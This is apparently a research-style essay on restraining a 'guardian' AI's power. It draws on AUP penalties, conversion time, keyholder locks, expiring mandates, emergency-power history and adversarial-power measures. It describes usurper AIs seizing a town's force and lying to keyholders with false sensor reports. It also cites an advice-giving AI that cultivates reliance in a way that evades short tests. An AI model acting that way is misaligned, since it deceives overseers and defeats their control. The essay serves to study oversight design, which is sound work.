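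Turchin doesn't recommend this plan and says that carrying it out could be dangerous and immoral. A country that overestimated its lead could start a world war, and one that succeeded could become a totalitarian or thoroughly corrupt world government. He would prefer a United Nations committee to prevent global risks, though he thinks it would need AI Police too. Even so, he concludes that the narrow-AI approach could be the only chance of stopping a hostile superintelligence.

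Each program in the plan might do only one thing, such as breaking codes, recognising faces or planning a war. Together they would let their owner control the world, which would help with almost any goal. Turchin adds that an AI whose advantage came from knowing more than its rivals could be "directly transformed" into AI Police, while one that won at nuclear strategy could not. If surveillance built for conquest is that easy to use for protection, its owner could presumably return it to conquest just as easily.

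Limiting an AI nanny's intelligence may still make it easier to control, which was Turchin's main reason for wanting the limit. But he also expected narrow AI to keep advancing while general AI lagged behind, and the most capable systems today are general-purpose language models.

### Uses that nobody listed

AUP measures a capability's breadth only against the auxiliary goals that designers have chosen. Suppose the cameras on the interceptor drones can follow anyone in the town. If none of the four auxiliary goals involves following people, the penalty is still 0.2. If the designers add a fifth goal, finding a particular person, for which the drones raise attainable utility from 10 to 30, the total gain is 28 on a baseline of 50. The penalty for the same drones then rises to 0.56.

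Adding goals can also reduce the penalty. If designers add 36 goals, each worth 10, that neither the drones nor the general force affects, the baseline rises to 400. The drones' penalty falls from 0.2 to 0.02, and the general force's penalty falls from 0.6 to 0.06. The general force's penalty is still three times the drones' penalty, so multiplying λ by ten would make up for the change. But a λ that works with one set of goals may be far too low or too high for another.

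Random goals are better for detecting general abilities than for detecting narrow ones. A general ability helps with so many goals that a small random sample will probably include some of them, but the ability to make one lethal virus might help with none of the sampled goals. If one random goal in a hundred would benefit from a particular hidden use, there is about a 74% chance that none of the 30 goals in Turner and colleagues' gridworlds would. Designers could add goals that represent the dangerous uses they know about, but they would then have to specify what counts as dangerous, which AUP was meant to make unnecessary.

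### Conversion time

A capability that has only one use today may have others after some work. Conversion time is how long that work takes. People can tolerate a dual-use capability, one that can serve both harmless and harmful ends, if:

conversion time > time to notice + time to stop it

Suppose the AI would need 30 days to make its interceptor drones able to fly outside the airspace above the power station. Inspectors visit every 7 days and could disable the drones within 5 days of finding a problem. If the AI started just after a visit, the inspectors would stop it by day 12, 18 days before it could finish. They could do this without knowing whether the AI intended to protect the station or seize power.

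Conversion also affects the penalty, because an AI that plans ahead counts what it could do with the drones after converting them. Suppose that each step lasts a day, the discount rate is 0.996, and converted drones would be as useful as the general force. A 30-day delay reduces the value of the later uses by only 11%, so the drones add 8 for the goal of keeping the station running and about 14.2 for the other three goals combined. The penalty is therefore 22.2/40, or 0.55, which is almost as high as the penalty for the general force. The guardian would install the drones only if λ were below about 0.72. The drones are now worth about 3.5 to the usurper, which would install them at any λ below about 6.4.

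If the AI expects inspectors to stop the conversion, it can't count on using the drones for anything else, and the penalty goes back to 0.2. So the drones count as single-purpose under the penalty only if people could actually keep them that way.

Locking equipment or storing essential parts elsewhere lengthens conversion time, but it can also delay protection. If the stored response force takes 2.5 days to deploy and a threat gives 3 days of warning, there is half a day left for unlocking. Fixed equipment avoids this problem. For example, a drone net over the station works immediately and can't be turned into an air force.

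### How nuclear inspectors use conversion time

Nuclear inspectors have used this idea for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. It defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material with which it can't rule out someone making a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. Conversion time is the time needed to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb.

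| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | as above | 1–3 weeks |
| Either one in irradiated reactor fuel | as above | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These times rest on the IAEA's pessimistic assumptions that the country already has every facility it needs, has tested its processes on substitute materials, and has finished all the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. The agency's analysts trace the routes by which a country could get bomb material without judging whether it intends to. AUP doesn't depend on intentions either, but the inspectors respond by checking quickly convertible material more often, instead of penalising every country for owning a reactor.

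The agency decides how often to check based on detection time, an estimate of how long it has to notice a step towards a bomb. Under older IAEA wording, reproduced in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, detection time should roughly match conversion time. Taken literally, this leaves no time to act on what inspectors find. Conversion time excludes transporting the material and assembling the bomb, which gives governments some extra time, but perhaps not enough to agree on a response.

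### Iran's breakout time

Uranium enrichment is a dual-use capability. The same centrifuges can raise the share of uranium-235 to the level used in most power-station fuel (less than 5%) or in weapons (about 90%). A country's breakout time is how long it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

In 2015, six powers and the European Union negotiated limits on Iran's nuclear programme. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* put Iran's breakout time at 2 to 3 months and said the agreement would extend it to at least a year, for at least ten years. Iran would reduce its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104 and its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kg to 300 kg. Inspectors would have regular access to all its nuclear facilities and would continuously monitor its uranium mills and centrifuge production. The agreement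 would make conversion slower and easier to notice while still letting Iran make reactor fuel.

The United States withdrew from the arrangement in 2018, and the IAEA verified from July 2019 that Iran was exceeding some of its limits. In February 2021 Iran ended the extra monitoring. By May 2025, US defence intelligence put Iran's breakout time at "probably less than one week", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). The IAEA still had regular access then, as the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* points out, but inspectors would have had to visit every few days to leave any time for a response.

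Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025 and began attacking the country again in February 2026. Breakout time is now unclear. Reuters' *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026) cites US intelligence estimates that Iran would need up to a year to build a weapon, but that estimate includes designing and making the bomb itself, so it isn't comparable with the earlier figure of a week. The Arms Control Association judged that Iran would have needed longer to build a weapon just before the February attacks than before the June 2025 strikes. US and Iranian officials say Iran hasn't resumed enrichment.

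Inspection has become much worse. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day and they still haven't seen the plant. The IAEA doesn't know exactly where it is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) gives Iran's reason for holding up talks. Iran may need longer to make bomb material than it did in May 2025, but people elsewhere are less likely to notice if it starts.

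US officials expected Iran's breakout time to stay under a year even if the country returned to the agreement's limits, because it had learned to run better centrifuges. A guardian AI that became a better engineer would similarly shorten the conversion time of everything it controlled, without building anything. The one-year estimate also covered only Iran's declared facilities, although the US government thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. In the same way, inspectors who watched only a guardian AI's interceptor drones wouldn't learn about a secret workshop.

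### Threats that nobody has foreseen

The main objection to narrow capabilities is that a guardian can't build one for a threat it hasn't thought of. Suppose drone strikes on the power station make up only part of the danger to the town. The general force deals with all of it and is worth building if λ is below 0.67. If the interceptor drones deal with a fraction f of the danger, their benefit is 0.4f and their penalty is 0.2, so they are worth installing if λ is below 2f. The interceptors therefore have the advantage only if they deal with more than a third of the danger. The general force does better against a wide range of threats, each unlikely.

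The guardian could build a separate narrow force for each threat. Suppose it builds four in turn, which raise the four auxiliary goals by 8, 6, 4 and 6. Each force increases the total by which the next increase is divided, so the penalties are 0.2, 0.125, 0.074 and 0.103. They add up to 0.50, not much less than the 0.6 for the general force, and the town still has no defense against a fifth kind of threat.

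The objection is weaker for equipment that stops many threats but has few uses. Masks protect against airborne viruses that don't exist yet, but nobody can use them to seize power. Secure software keeps out attackers even if nobody foresaw their methods, as long as its security proof covers what they do. Most passive defences are like this, since they don't need to identify or overpower an attacker.

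A guardian can do several of its tasks with narrow capabilities. It can harden buildings and software, keep stocks of vaccine against known diseases, run alarms for known signs of danger, and defend fixed sites such as power stations. With structured transparency, it could also search sensitive data for a specific pattern without reading the rest.

Some capabilities built for a narrow task can be converted to other uses almost instantly. A program that disconnects infected computers can disconnect healthy ones, and satellites that shoot down missiles during launch might also be able to stop a rival from launching its own satellites. Conversion time is not a useful measure in these cases, so designers would have to rely more on limits on scale. For example, the program might be able to disconnect no more than ten machines for an hour before a person had to approve more. That limit would allow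 it to contain a small intrusion but not a large one.

Other protective tasks need general capabilities. Looking for unknown threats means collecting data before anyone knows what to look for. Developing a treatment for a new disease needs a laboratory that can work on many diseases, though people could run it and the guardian could just raise the alarm. A force that can subdue any armed group can probably subdue the town's police as well. Preventing anyone in the world from building a dangerous AI may be the hardest task to do with narrow capabilities. The guardian would need to find hidden laboratories anywhere and shut them down against their owners' will, and it could use the same capabilities to shut down other organizations, such as newspapers.

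## Who holds the capability between emergencies

A town that needs a general force doesn't have to give it to the AI. Its people can buy the vehicles and drones, train the crews and keep control of the equipment. The force exists before any attack, but the AI can't use it until someone grants access.

### The penalty on a locked force

In the earlier example, owning the force raised the AI's total attainable utility from 40 to 64, so the penalty was 24/40, or 0.6. Now suppose keyholders will release the force only if an attack comes, which has a 2% chance, and the AI could then do as much with it as if it had always owned it. The expected gain is 2% of 24, or 0.48, and the penalty is 0.48/40, or 0.012.

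The guardian loses nothing, because it only wanted the force to defend against an attack. The protection is still worth 0.4, so the guardian will set up the force whenever λ is below about 33. The usurper could have used the force at any time, but now has only a 2% chance of getting it, so the force is worth 0.08 to it instead of 4. Its penalty shrinks by the same factor, so it will still set up the force only when λ is below 6.67. Any λ between 6.67 and 33 therefore stops the usurper and lets the guardian build, which no λ did when the AI owned the force.

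The result depends on how likely a release is, whatever the reason for it:

| Chance of a release | Penalty | Guardian builds if λ is below | Usurper builds if λ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.012 | 33 | 6.67 |
| 10% | 0.06 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| 50% | 0.3 | 1.33 | 6.67 |
| 100% (the AI owns the force) | 0.6 | 0.67 | 6.67 |

Keyholders might release the force by mistake, or because the AI tricked them. An AI that runs the town's sensors supplies most of their evidence, so a usurper could report an attack that isn't happening. The keyholders need at least one source of information that the AI doesn't control, such as people posted at the edge of town. An accurate AUP calculation would reflect this weakness, because a Q-value assumes the best plan, and the best plan may include lying to the keyholders. For an AI that could persuade anyone to do anything, the penalty would return to 0.6.

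Stuart Armstrong pointed out to Turner that a score based on the AI's own future options also falls when the AI merely restricts itself. People, rather than the AI, therefore have to set the lock and control it.

### On-demand access and break-glass accounts

Companies have a small version of this problem with their computer administrators. Someone has to be able to reset passwords and change security settings, but an account with those rights is also what an intruder most wants. Under on-demand access, administrators normally have no special rights. They are eligible to request them when a job requires it, and the rights expire automatically after a set time. If the job takes two hours a week, a stolen account has full rights about 1% of the time.

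The system that grants the rights can fail, though, and then nobody can get in to repair it. Microsoft advises organisations that use Entra, its service for managing sign-ins, to keep at least two emergency "break glass" accounts for when the normal administrative accounts don't work. AdminDroid's *Best Practices for Break Glass Accounts in Microsoft Entra* recommends giving these accounts full rights permanently, so that they don't depend on the activation step. They are therefore standing capabilities, and only people and procedures prevent their use between emergencies.

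Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* says that organisations should log and investigate every use of these accounts, test them every quarter, and change the credentials every 90 days, or immediately when staff change. An organisation that skips the tests may discover during a crisis that its credentials have expired. An older Microsoft guide describes how to email and text other administrators whenever someone signs in to one of the accounts. Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities, adds that testers should check that these alerts arrive, and should simulate an outage.

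An alert doesn't stop anyone from using the account, but it works because other administrators can step in and can usually reverse a bad change to a computer system. A guardian's power to disconnect computers could reasonably be protected this way. An alert would work less well for an armed force, because the crews might already be at the town hall when people received it.

Testing is also riskier with a guardian. If the town handed over its whole force for a drill every quarter, a usurper would be certain to get control of it within three months. The town could instead test a small part of the force at a time, or have human officers command the crews during drills.

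### Two-person rules

Nuclear weapons have long had locks that no single person can open. Under the US two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each of the two people present must know the procedures well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys together, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. Many weapons also have a coded lock, so the crew holding the weapon can't arm it until someone higher up sends the code.

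A second key makes misuse less likely but makes it easier for a release to fail. Suppose each keyholder independently has a 1% chance of being willing to misuse the town's force and a 5% chance of being out of reach in an emergency. Having more keyholders than the lock requires makes a large difference:

| Keys needed | Chance that enough holders would misuse the force | Chance that too few are within reach |
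|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| 2 of 5 | about 0.1% | about 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | about 0.001% | about 0.1% |

On both counts, requiring three keys out of five is better than having a single keyholder. The figures assume that the holders fail independently, which is plausible for illness and bribery but much less so for deception, because one convincing false alarm could persuade all five at once. The rule therefore protects a town well against a corrupt keyholder but less well against an AI that is good at lying.

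The US rule covers the people who handle and launch the weapons, but not the decision to launch, which the President can make without anyone else's approval. The President may have less than ten minutes to decide, which leaves little time to find a second person who agrees.

### The time a release takes

A lock adds a step to every response, so a locked force arrives in time only if:

release time + use time < warning time

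A release that takes an hour is harmless when an attack gives 3 days of warning, because the town's stored force has half a day to spare. The same release is useless against a missile that arrives in 30 minutes. Computer intruders have an average breakout time of 29 minutes, so defenders who needed 19 minutes to notice one would have 10 minutes left to find a keyholder. In the 27-second case, nobody would have had time to approve a release.

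In an epidemic whose cases double every five days, releasing a vaccine stockpile an hour late means about 0.6% more cases by the time vaccination starts, and releasing it a week late means 2.6 times as many.

Suppose that half of the danger to a town comes from attacks with days of warning and half from attacks with minutes of warning, and that an unlocked force could stop both. A lock that takes an hour to release then halves the value of the protection, from 0.4 units to 0.2. If a takeover by the AI would do 100 units of harm and the lock would reliably prevent it, the lock is worth having as long as the chance that the AI is a usurper is above about 0.2%. It is hard to establish that the chance is lower than that, so a town might sensibly accept the delay.

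Keyholders could save time by releasing the force at the first sign of trouble and recalling it if the alarm proved false. But if only one alarm in ten were real, this would raise the chance of a release from 2% to 20%, and the lock stops giving the guardian an advantage at 10%.

A better remedy is to have keyholders on duty all the time. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure took 19 hours to respond to its intruder because its volunteers had to assemble in person. Keeping two keyholders on duty around the clock would require at least nine people working 40 hours a week, which is affordable for a country but a lot for a small charity. Even then, keyholders need a few minutes to understand what they are approving. For faster threats, the guardian needs some power it can use without asking, and all the town can do is keep that power small.

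### Money that lapses

A lock controls when a release begins. To make sure it ends, people can give permission that expires on a fixed date unless renewed. Supporters of the permission then have to win a vote to keep it, instead of its opponents having to win a vote or a court case to withdraw it, as they would with an ordinary permission.

The best-known example is the US Constitution's limit on army funding, which grew out of English experience. James II kept 30,000 troops in peacetime and paid for them out of his own revenue. After the revolution of 1688, the Bill of Rights made it illegal to keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, and Parliament then funded the army one year at a time.

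The delegates who drafted the US Constitution considered several limits on the army, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army Clause, Part 2* (2024). Elbridge Gerry proposed a cap of two or three thousand soldiers in peacetime. The others rejected it, and Jonathan Dayton observed that countries generally prepare for war during peace. Charles Pinckney wanted army funding to lapse after one year. The convention settled on two years, and Gerry asked why it shouldn't be one. Roger Sherman replied that two years matched the elections to the House of Representatives, and that Congress might not be in session when a one-year grant ran out.

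Alexander Hamilton defended the result in the Federalist essays, which urged Americans to ratify the Constitution. In *Federalist 25*, from December 1787, he attacked the stricter alternative, a ban on armies in peacetime. If the ban covered raising troops, he argued, the United States couldn't lawfully prepare to defend itself until an enemy had crossed its borders. This is the warning-time argument for standing capability. If the ban allowed troops while a danger lasted, the government itself would judge whether the danger remained, and it could easily invent or provoke dangers.

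He also thought that a rule people can't keep does lasting damage, because each breach, even a necessary one, makes the next easier to excuse. Pennsylvania's Bill of Rights said that the state ought not to keep standing armies in peacetime, yet the state had just decided to raise troops to deal with local disorder. A town that required a unanimous vote of its residents to release the force would probably break its own rule in the first real emergency.

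In *Federalist 26*, Hamilton expected the two-year limit to work because Congress would have to debate the army in public at least once every two years, and the opposition would have every reason to raise the alarm. He thought an army big enough to threaten liberty could grow only gradually, so a conspiracy would have to survive several elections without anyone exposing it.

That argument assumes the AI's force grows slowly. If the force could double every three months, it would be 256 times as large after two years. If the town's police could overpower a force up to four times its present size, the town would need to vote on renewal at least every six months. The time between votes has to be shorter than the time it would take the force to outgrow the police's ability to overpower it.

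In *Brutus 10* (1788), an opponent of the Constitution who wrote as "Brutus" agreed with Hamilton that the country needed frontier garrisons and should be able to raise an army when an attack was imminent. But he didn't think Congress should therefore have general discretion to keep one. He proposed a clause that allowed troops only to guard arsenals, hold necessary frontier posts, and meet a threatened attack, and that required the assent of two-thirds of the members of Congress for any troops in peacetime. He approved of how Massachusetts had dealt with a rebellion, by raising troops for six months, after which they were to disband.

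The two proposals guard against different failures. Brutus's list of purposes would keep a force from gradually taking on other work, but a government could still invent a threat, as Hamilton had said it could under the peacetime ban. Hamilton's vote doesn't require proof of a danger, but members can renew the money out of habit, as another opponent, the "Federal Farmer", expected they would.

The same doubt affects the AI's penalty. Suppose each step lasts a day, the discount rate is 0.996, and the town's AI can use the force until a permission expires. If the AI expects the town to take the force back after 30 days, it can count on only about 11% of the original gain, and the penalty is 0.068 instead of 0.6. With a two-year permission, it keeps 95% of the gain, and the penalty is 0.57. If the AI expects the permission to be renewed every time, the penalty is 0.6 however short the term.

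### How the two-year limit weakened

The limit still stands, but it now covers much less. In 1904 the Solicitor General, a senior government lawyer, considered whether the Army could sign a contract with payments that might run for more than two years. He concluded that the limit applied only to raising and supporting an army in the strict sense, not to the cost of arming and equipping it (Congressional Research Service, *The Army Clause, Part 3*, 2024). In 1948 the Attorney General relied on that opinion to exempt aircraft. The Supreme Court has never ruled on this reading.

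Just Security's *The Constitution’s Forgotten Term Limit on Military Power* (2026) argues that the 1904 opinion was wrong, partly because early Congresses funded soldiers' pay, cannons, clothing and horses together in a single short-term law. On the narrow reading, the limit covers little besides pay. The article is mainly concerned with a 2025 law that granted $156 billion in military funding for four years. It roughly estimates that this law cut the share of military funding that complies with the limit from about 83% to 68%. It also estimates that restoring the full limit would cost at most about $20.3 billion a year, or 2.4% of defence spending, mostly because contractors would charge more for the risk of losing their funding.

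The exemption for equipment would matter far more for a guardian AI, because its force might be almost all equipment. A fleet of drones has no payroll, so a limit on pay alone wouldn't restrict it. Designers would have to attach the expiry date to something the fleet can't run without, such as codes that change every month or spare parts that only people can supply. Some equipment expires by itself. The satellites of the proposed US missile shield would last five years, so an AI running the shield would lose most of it if people stopped launching replacements.

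Lapses can also come at a bad time. An attacker who knew the renewal date could wait for it, and a quarrel over something else could hold up the vote. Congress has often failed to renew the government's funding by the deadline and is considering a bill that would continue it automatically. Lawrence, Nevitt and Powell (2026) object that this would fund the Army permanently, which the two-year limit forbids. A town could avoid the dilemma by letting different parts of the force expire in different months, so that it would lose only one part if it missed a vote.

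### Whether governments give emergency powers back

States of emergency are the closest thing to a large-scale trial of locked power. The constitution sets out exceptional powers in advance, and leaders can use them only after an emergency is declared and are supposed to give them up when it ends.

In *Autocratization by Decree*, the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If a democracy had a 2% chance of starting to decline in a normal year, its chance in a year under emergency would be 3.5%. Most such years would still pass without a decline starting, but over ten of them the risk would be 30%, compared with 18% over ten normal years.

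*Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019) describes its authors' method and gives an earlier estimate. It measured democracy with data from the Varieties of Democracy project, which collects the judgements of more than 3,000 experts on individual countries. The data showed 54 cases of substantial erosion or breakdown. After adjustment for factors such as economic development and inequality, democracies were 59% more likely to decline under an emergency. When an emergency coincided with a significant decline, democracy eventually collapsed in 86% of cases.

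These figures don't prove that emergency powers cause the decline. A leader who already plans to dismantle democracy has a good reason to declare an emergency, so emergencies and decline would go together even if the powers corrupted nobody. This second explanation is just as worrying for a guardian AI, because it means the people most eager for a release are often those who shouldn't get it, such as a would-be usurper.

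In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Patrick Peltz studied consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. Emergencies that followed man-made events within the country were associated with democratic decline, but those that followed natural disasters were not. Abuse was also less likely in countries with an independent high court, an opposition able to investigate the government, and well-designed emergency rules. This fits the idea that the evidence for a release should come from someone other than whoever asks for it. Everyone can see a flood, but a government can exaggerate a conspiracy or make one up.

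Adding legal requirements for declaring an emergency doesn't always help. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* compares 853 declarations of emergency with the constitutions they relied on and finds that 115 (13%) were unlawful. Declarations were more likely to be unconstitutional under autocratic governments, but also where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. One possible reason is that a longer list of requirements gives a government more to violate. Another is that governments bypass requirements they find too slow, as Hamilton would have predicted.

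The COVID-19 pandemic strained these rules almost everywhere at once. By the end of November 2020, 61% of countries had adopted measures that were disproportionate, illegal, indefinite or unnecessary, according to International IDEA's *Global democratic trends before and during COVID-19 pandemic*. The share was 90% among countries that were already undemocratic and 43% among democracies. Lührmann (2020) warned that leaders often keep emergency rules after the situation improves, but also counted 47 countries where the response put democracy at no risk. Public Seminar's *Five Lessons for Democracy from the COVID-19 Pandemic* argues that most European democracies kept to liberal democratic norms.

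Good Authority's *Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely?* explains that some scholars expect a ratchet, in which governments expand in each crisis and never fully shrink back. The evidence suggests that this pattern is common but far from universal, and that it depends a good deal on who else has power when the crisis ends.

### How holders keep what they borrowed

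The Israel Democracy Institute compared five countries where democracy had declined: South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey. The comparison shows how leaders keep powers that were supposed to be temporary. It can't show how often emergencies end badly, because the researchers chose countries that had already declined. The institute notes that many democracies come through emergencies intact.

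From 2015, Hungary's government declared successive, sometimes overlapping emergencies over migration, COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine, and often used powers unrelated to the crisis. It also repeatedly amended the constitution's emergency rules, which gave it more authority and less oversight.

Turkey's government used a state of emergency to change the rules that would apply after it ended. The emergency began after the failed coup of 2016 and lasted two years, during which the government pushed through constitutional amendments that moved sweeping powers to the presidency. After it ended in 2018, President Erdoğan could still govern by decree.

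Each case suggests a rule for a guardian's keyholders. A new threat shouldn't extend a release already under way, so the force should return to its depot before anyone can ask for it again. And nobody should be able to change the rules for releasing the force while it is out. Both rules carry a risk, because a second attack might come while the crews are driving back.

South Korea is the hopeful case. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law and ordered soldiers to seize the National Assembly. Large crowds came out, parliamentary staff worked to keep the assembly open, and some of the security forces hesitated. The attempt failed within a night, and Yoon later lost his office. The hesitation mattered because orders to soldiers pass through many people, any of whom may refuse. If an AI controlled drones directly, nobody would be in a position to refuse, so a town that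 wanted this protection would need human crews who could refuse the AI's orders.

### Taking the force back

Every mechanism for ending a release assumes that the holder will comply. Hamilton's opponents objected that an executive with a large enough army could ignore the two-year limit on army funding, because the army could seize whatever money it needed. He answered that nobody could build an army that size in peacetime without a believable excuse. If a war required one, he thought that would be "one of those calamities for which there is neither preventative nor cure".

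The Anti-Federalist writer Brutus feared the army more than the politicians. Julius Caesar and Oliver Cromwell both held their commands lawfully and then overthrew the governments that had appointed them. At the end of the American war of independence, an anonymous writer urged the officers not to give up their arms until they had received justice. Brutus thought the country escaped only because its commander, George Washington, refused to go along. A town that releases its force to an AI would likewise be relying on the AI's character, and the lock was meant to avoid that.

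The town can do better by making sure the AI doesn't control when a release ends. The drones might need a new code every hour, sent by keyholders from somewhere the force can't reach, or they might carry only enough fuel for one operation. The town could also release the force in stages, never having more out at once than its police and neighbours could defeat. This cap limits the AI's adversarial power, meaning how much worse off others would be if it turned against them. The cap fails when the attacker is stronger than the police and neighbours combined, because any force that could beat the attacker could also beat them.

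Goertzel's AI Nanny also has a mandate that expires, but only after 200 years, and the Nanny would control robots and factories throughout. By then, everyone who agreed to the terms would be dead, and nobody else would have a force of their own to hold the Nanny to them.

A lock also gives the keyholders power. The penalty applies only to the AI, so it is equally low whether the keys belong to five honest officials or to a mayor who plans to cancel the next election. Hamilton thought an army was safest with the people the public trusted least, because the public would watch them. On that view, the town should prefer keyholders from rival parties, or from the neighbouring towns that would be threatened next.

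## Measuring power over people instead of the AI's own abilities

A lock on the town's force lowers the AI's penalty because it leaves the AI less able to pursue its auxiliary goals. Residents are more directly concerned with what the AI could do to them. AUP penalises the AI for getting better at forecasting the weather just as it does for gaining control of the roads, though only the latter threatens anyone.

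If every gain in an AI's power took power from people, it wouldn't matter whose power a penalty measured. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) suggests that power is at least partly rivalrous among agents that want different things and won't defer to one another, since one of them can be sure of getting what it wants only if the others can't prevent it. The paper leaves open when this holds. An AI that gets better at forecasting the weather takes no power from the residents, so a measure of the AI's abilities will sometimes overstate the danger. It can also understate the danger, for example when the AI gains a weapon that serves none of the auxiliary goals.

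### Adversarial power

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much one agent could cut another's reward by acting against it for a single step:

power of B over A = (A's expected reward if B acts as usual) − (A's expected reward if B does its worst to A for one step)

They illustrate this with the Attack-Defense game, in which two players choose their moves at the same time. Each can play an exposed move, play a guarded move, or attack. A player who doesn't attack earns:

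| Player's move | If the other doesn't attack | If the other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 3 | 0 |
| Guarded | 2 | 2 |

An attacker always earns 0, so two players who care only about reward both choose the exposed move. Each then has 3 units of power over the other, because either could attack, even though attacking would be foolish. A player has no power over an opponent who chooses the guarded move. If each player's reward is reduced by λ times the other's power over them, the exposed move is worth 3 − 3λ and the guarded move is worth 2, so the guarded move is better when λ exceeds 1/3.

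Li and Dennis prove that this penalty has the same effect as a game in which, with probability λ, an adversary takes control of another player for one randomly chosen step. An exposed player then earns 3 with probability 1 − λ and 0 otherwise, which again averages 3 − 3λ. A designer can therefore interpret λ as the probability of a betrayal, which isn't possible with the λ in AUP.

They also point out that the penalty has to apply in every situation, including those that arise only after something has gone wrong. If it applied only at the start, agents that had suffered one betrayal would go back to trusting each other completely, because the penalty would have accounted for only one betrayal.

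### The shared pot

Li and Dennis trained pairs of agents in a game based on *Overcooked*, where two cooks make soup for a shared reward. One cook could reach only onions and the other only tomatoes, and each soup needed three of the same ingredient. Each cook had a private pot, and both could reach a closer one in the middle. They could make nine soups in a round if one of them used the middle pot, and eight if they used only the private pots. But either cook could ruin a soup in the middle pot by adding the wrong ingredient. In another version, the ingredients were chemicals, and a wrong mixture caused an explosion with a penalty of 100,000 points.

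| Kitchen | Reward | Power over one cook | Power over the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup, no penalty | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| Soup, λ = 0.25 | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |
| Chemicals, no penalty | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| Chemicals, λ = 0.0001 | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

The penalty reduced the reward by about a tenth in both kitchens. It cut power by about 60% in the soup kitchen and by a factor of more than a thousand in the chemical one. These figures are averages over five runs. Without a penalty, the chemical kitchen's figures varied enormously, partly because different cooks used the middle pot in different runs.

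The method in the table calculates the other cook's worst action at every step. Li and Dennis also tried a simpler method, which trains agents against occasional random betrayals. With a betrayal on one step in 10,000, the chemical cooks still ended up with power of about 297,000 and 78,000 over each other, because they met too few betrayals to learn from. A guardian's betrayal might be even rarer. Calculating the worst action avoids this problem but needs a simulator that researchers can reset and replay, which is easy to build for a kitchen but very hard for a town.

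### Adversarial power in the town

Li and Dennis's agents limit the power that others hold over them. To restrain a guardian AI, designers would instead penalise it for the power it holds over residents.

Suppose the residents' prospects are worth 10 when the AI uses its response force as intended, and 2 after the worst misuse. The AI's adversarial power is then 8. If keyholders in neighbouring towns control the force, a dishonest AI might only be able to waste some of the town's money on false alarms. That would leave the residents at 9, so the AI's power would be 1. Protection is worth 0.4, as before, so without any force the residents' prospects would be worth 9.6.

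| Arrangement | Normal value | Worst case | Adversarial power | Worth having if λ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI owns the force | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0.05 |
| Outside keyholders | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0.4 |

If λ is the chance of a betrayal, the town should let the AI own the force only if the town estimates that chance to be below 5%. With outside keyholders, the town could accept a chance of up to 40%.

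A usurper would incur the same penalties as a guardian. It gains 4 from a force it owns, so it would build one at any λ below 0.5, while a guardian would stop at 0.05. When the AI owns the force, penalizing adversarial power therefore can't stop the usurper without also stopping the guardian. Adding keyholders solves this problem, as it did under AUP. If they release the force only 2% of the time, the usurper's gain falls to 0.08, and any λ between 0.08 and 0.4 stops the usurper but not the guardian.

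The new measure does better on abilities that AUP misjudges. A weather computer or a better fire engine gives the AI little or no adversarial power, so a guardian could have both with almost no penalty. The ability to make one lethal virus would give the AI enormous adversarial power. AUP's random auxiliary goals could easily miss that ability, but the new measure would penalize it heavily, as long as whoever did the calculation knew the AI had it.

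These improvements require designers to know what residents value. Another problem, which Li and Dennis note, is that a player whose moves are all equally bad for someone has no power over that person under this measure. An AI that had already reduced the residents to 2 and couldn't make things any worse would therefore have no adversarial power and would stop incurring a penalty.

Oberman's *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) avoids this by defining a person's power as what they can guarantee no matter what the AI does. When an AI owns the force, the residents can guarantee themselves only 2, whether it has already oppressed them or merely could. Oberman links this definition to the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, under which people are unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if that person never does.

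### Slow misuse

The figure of 8 holds only if the AI can do its worst in one step, as in a coup. But an AI could use its patrols to close a meeting hall one day and a newspaper the next, taking 0.1 from the residents' prospects each day. Its one-step power would be only 0.1, but after 80 days the residents would have lost 8. Li and Dennis leave misuse over several steps to future work.

Oberman shows that limiting the AI's effect on each step can guarantee very little. Suppose a person can earn between 0 and 1 on each step, the discount factor is 0.99, and the AI can change the probability of any outcome by at most one percentage point per step. Oberman's bound on the person's total loss is 0.01/(1 − 0.99)², or 100. That is also the most the person could ever have earned, so the bound doesn't rule out losing everything.

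Oberman's own model concerns an AI that can only give advice. People follow some share of the advice, and the share grows as they get used to following it. An AI rewarded for approval may then do best by first making people rely on it. In his worked example, the best strategy is just to answer questions if a session lasts fifteen rounds but to cultivate reliance if it lasts sixteen, so a test that stopped after fifteen rounds would not reveal the problem.

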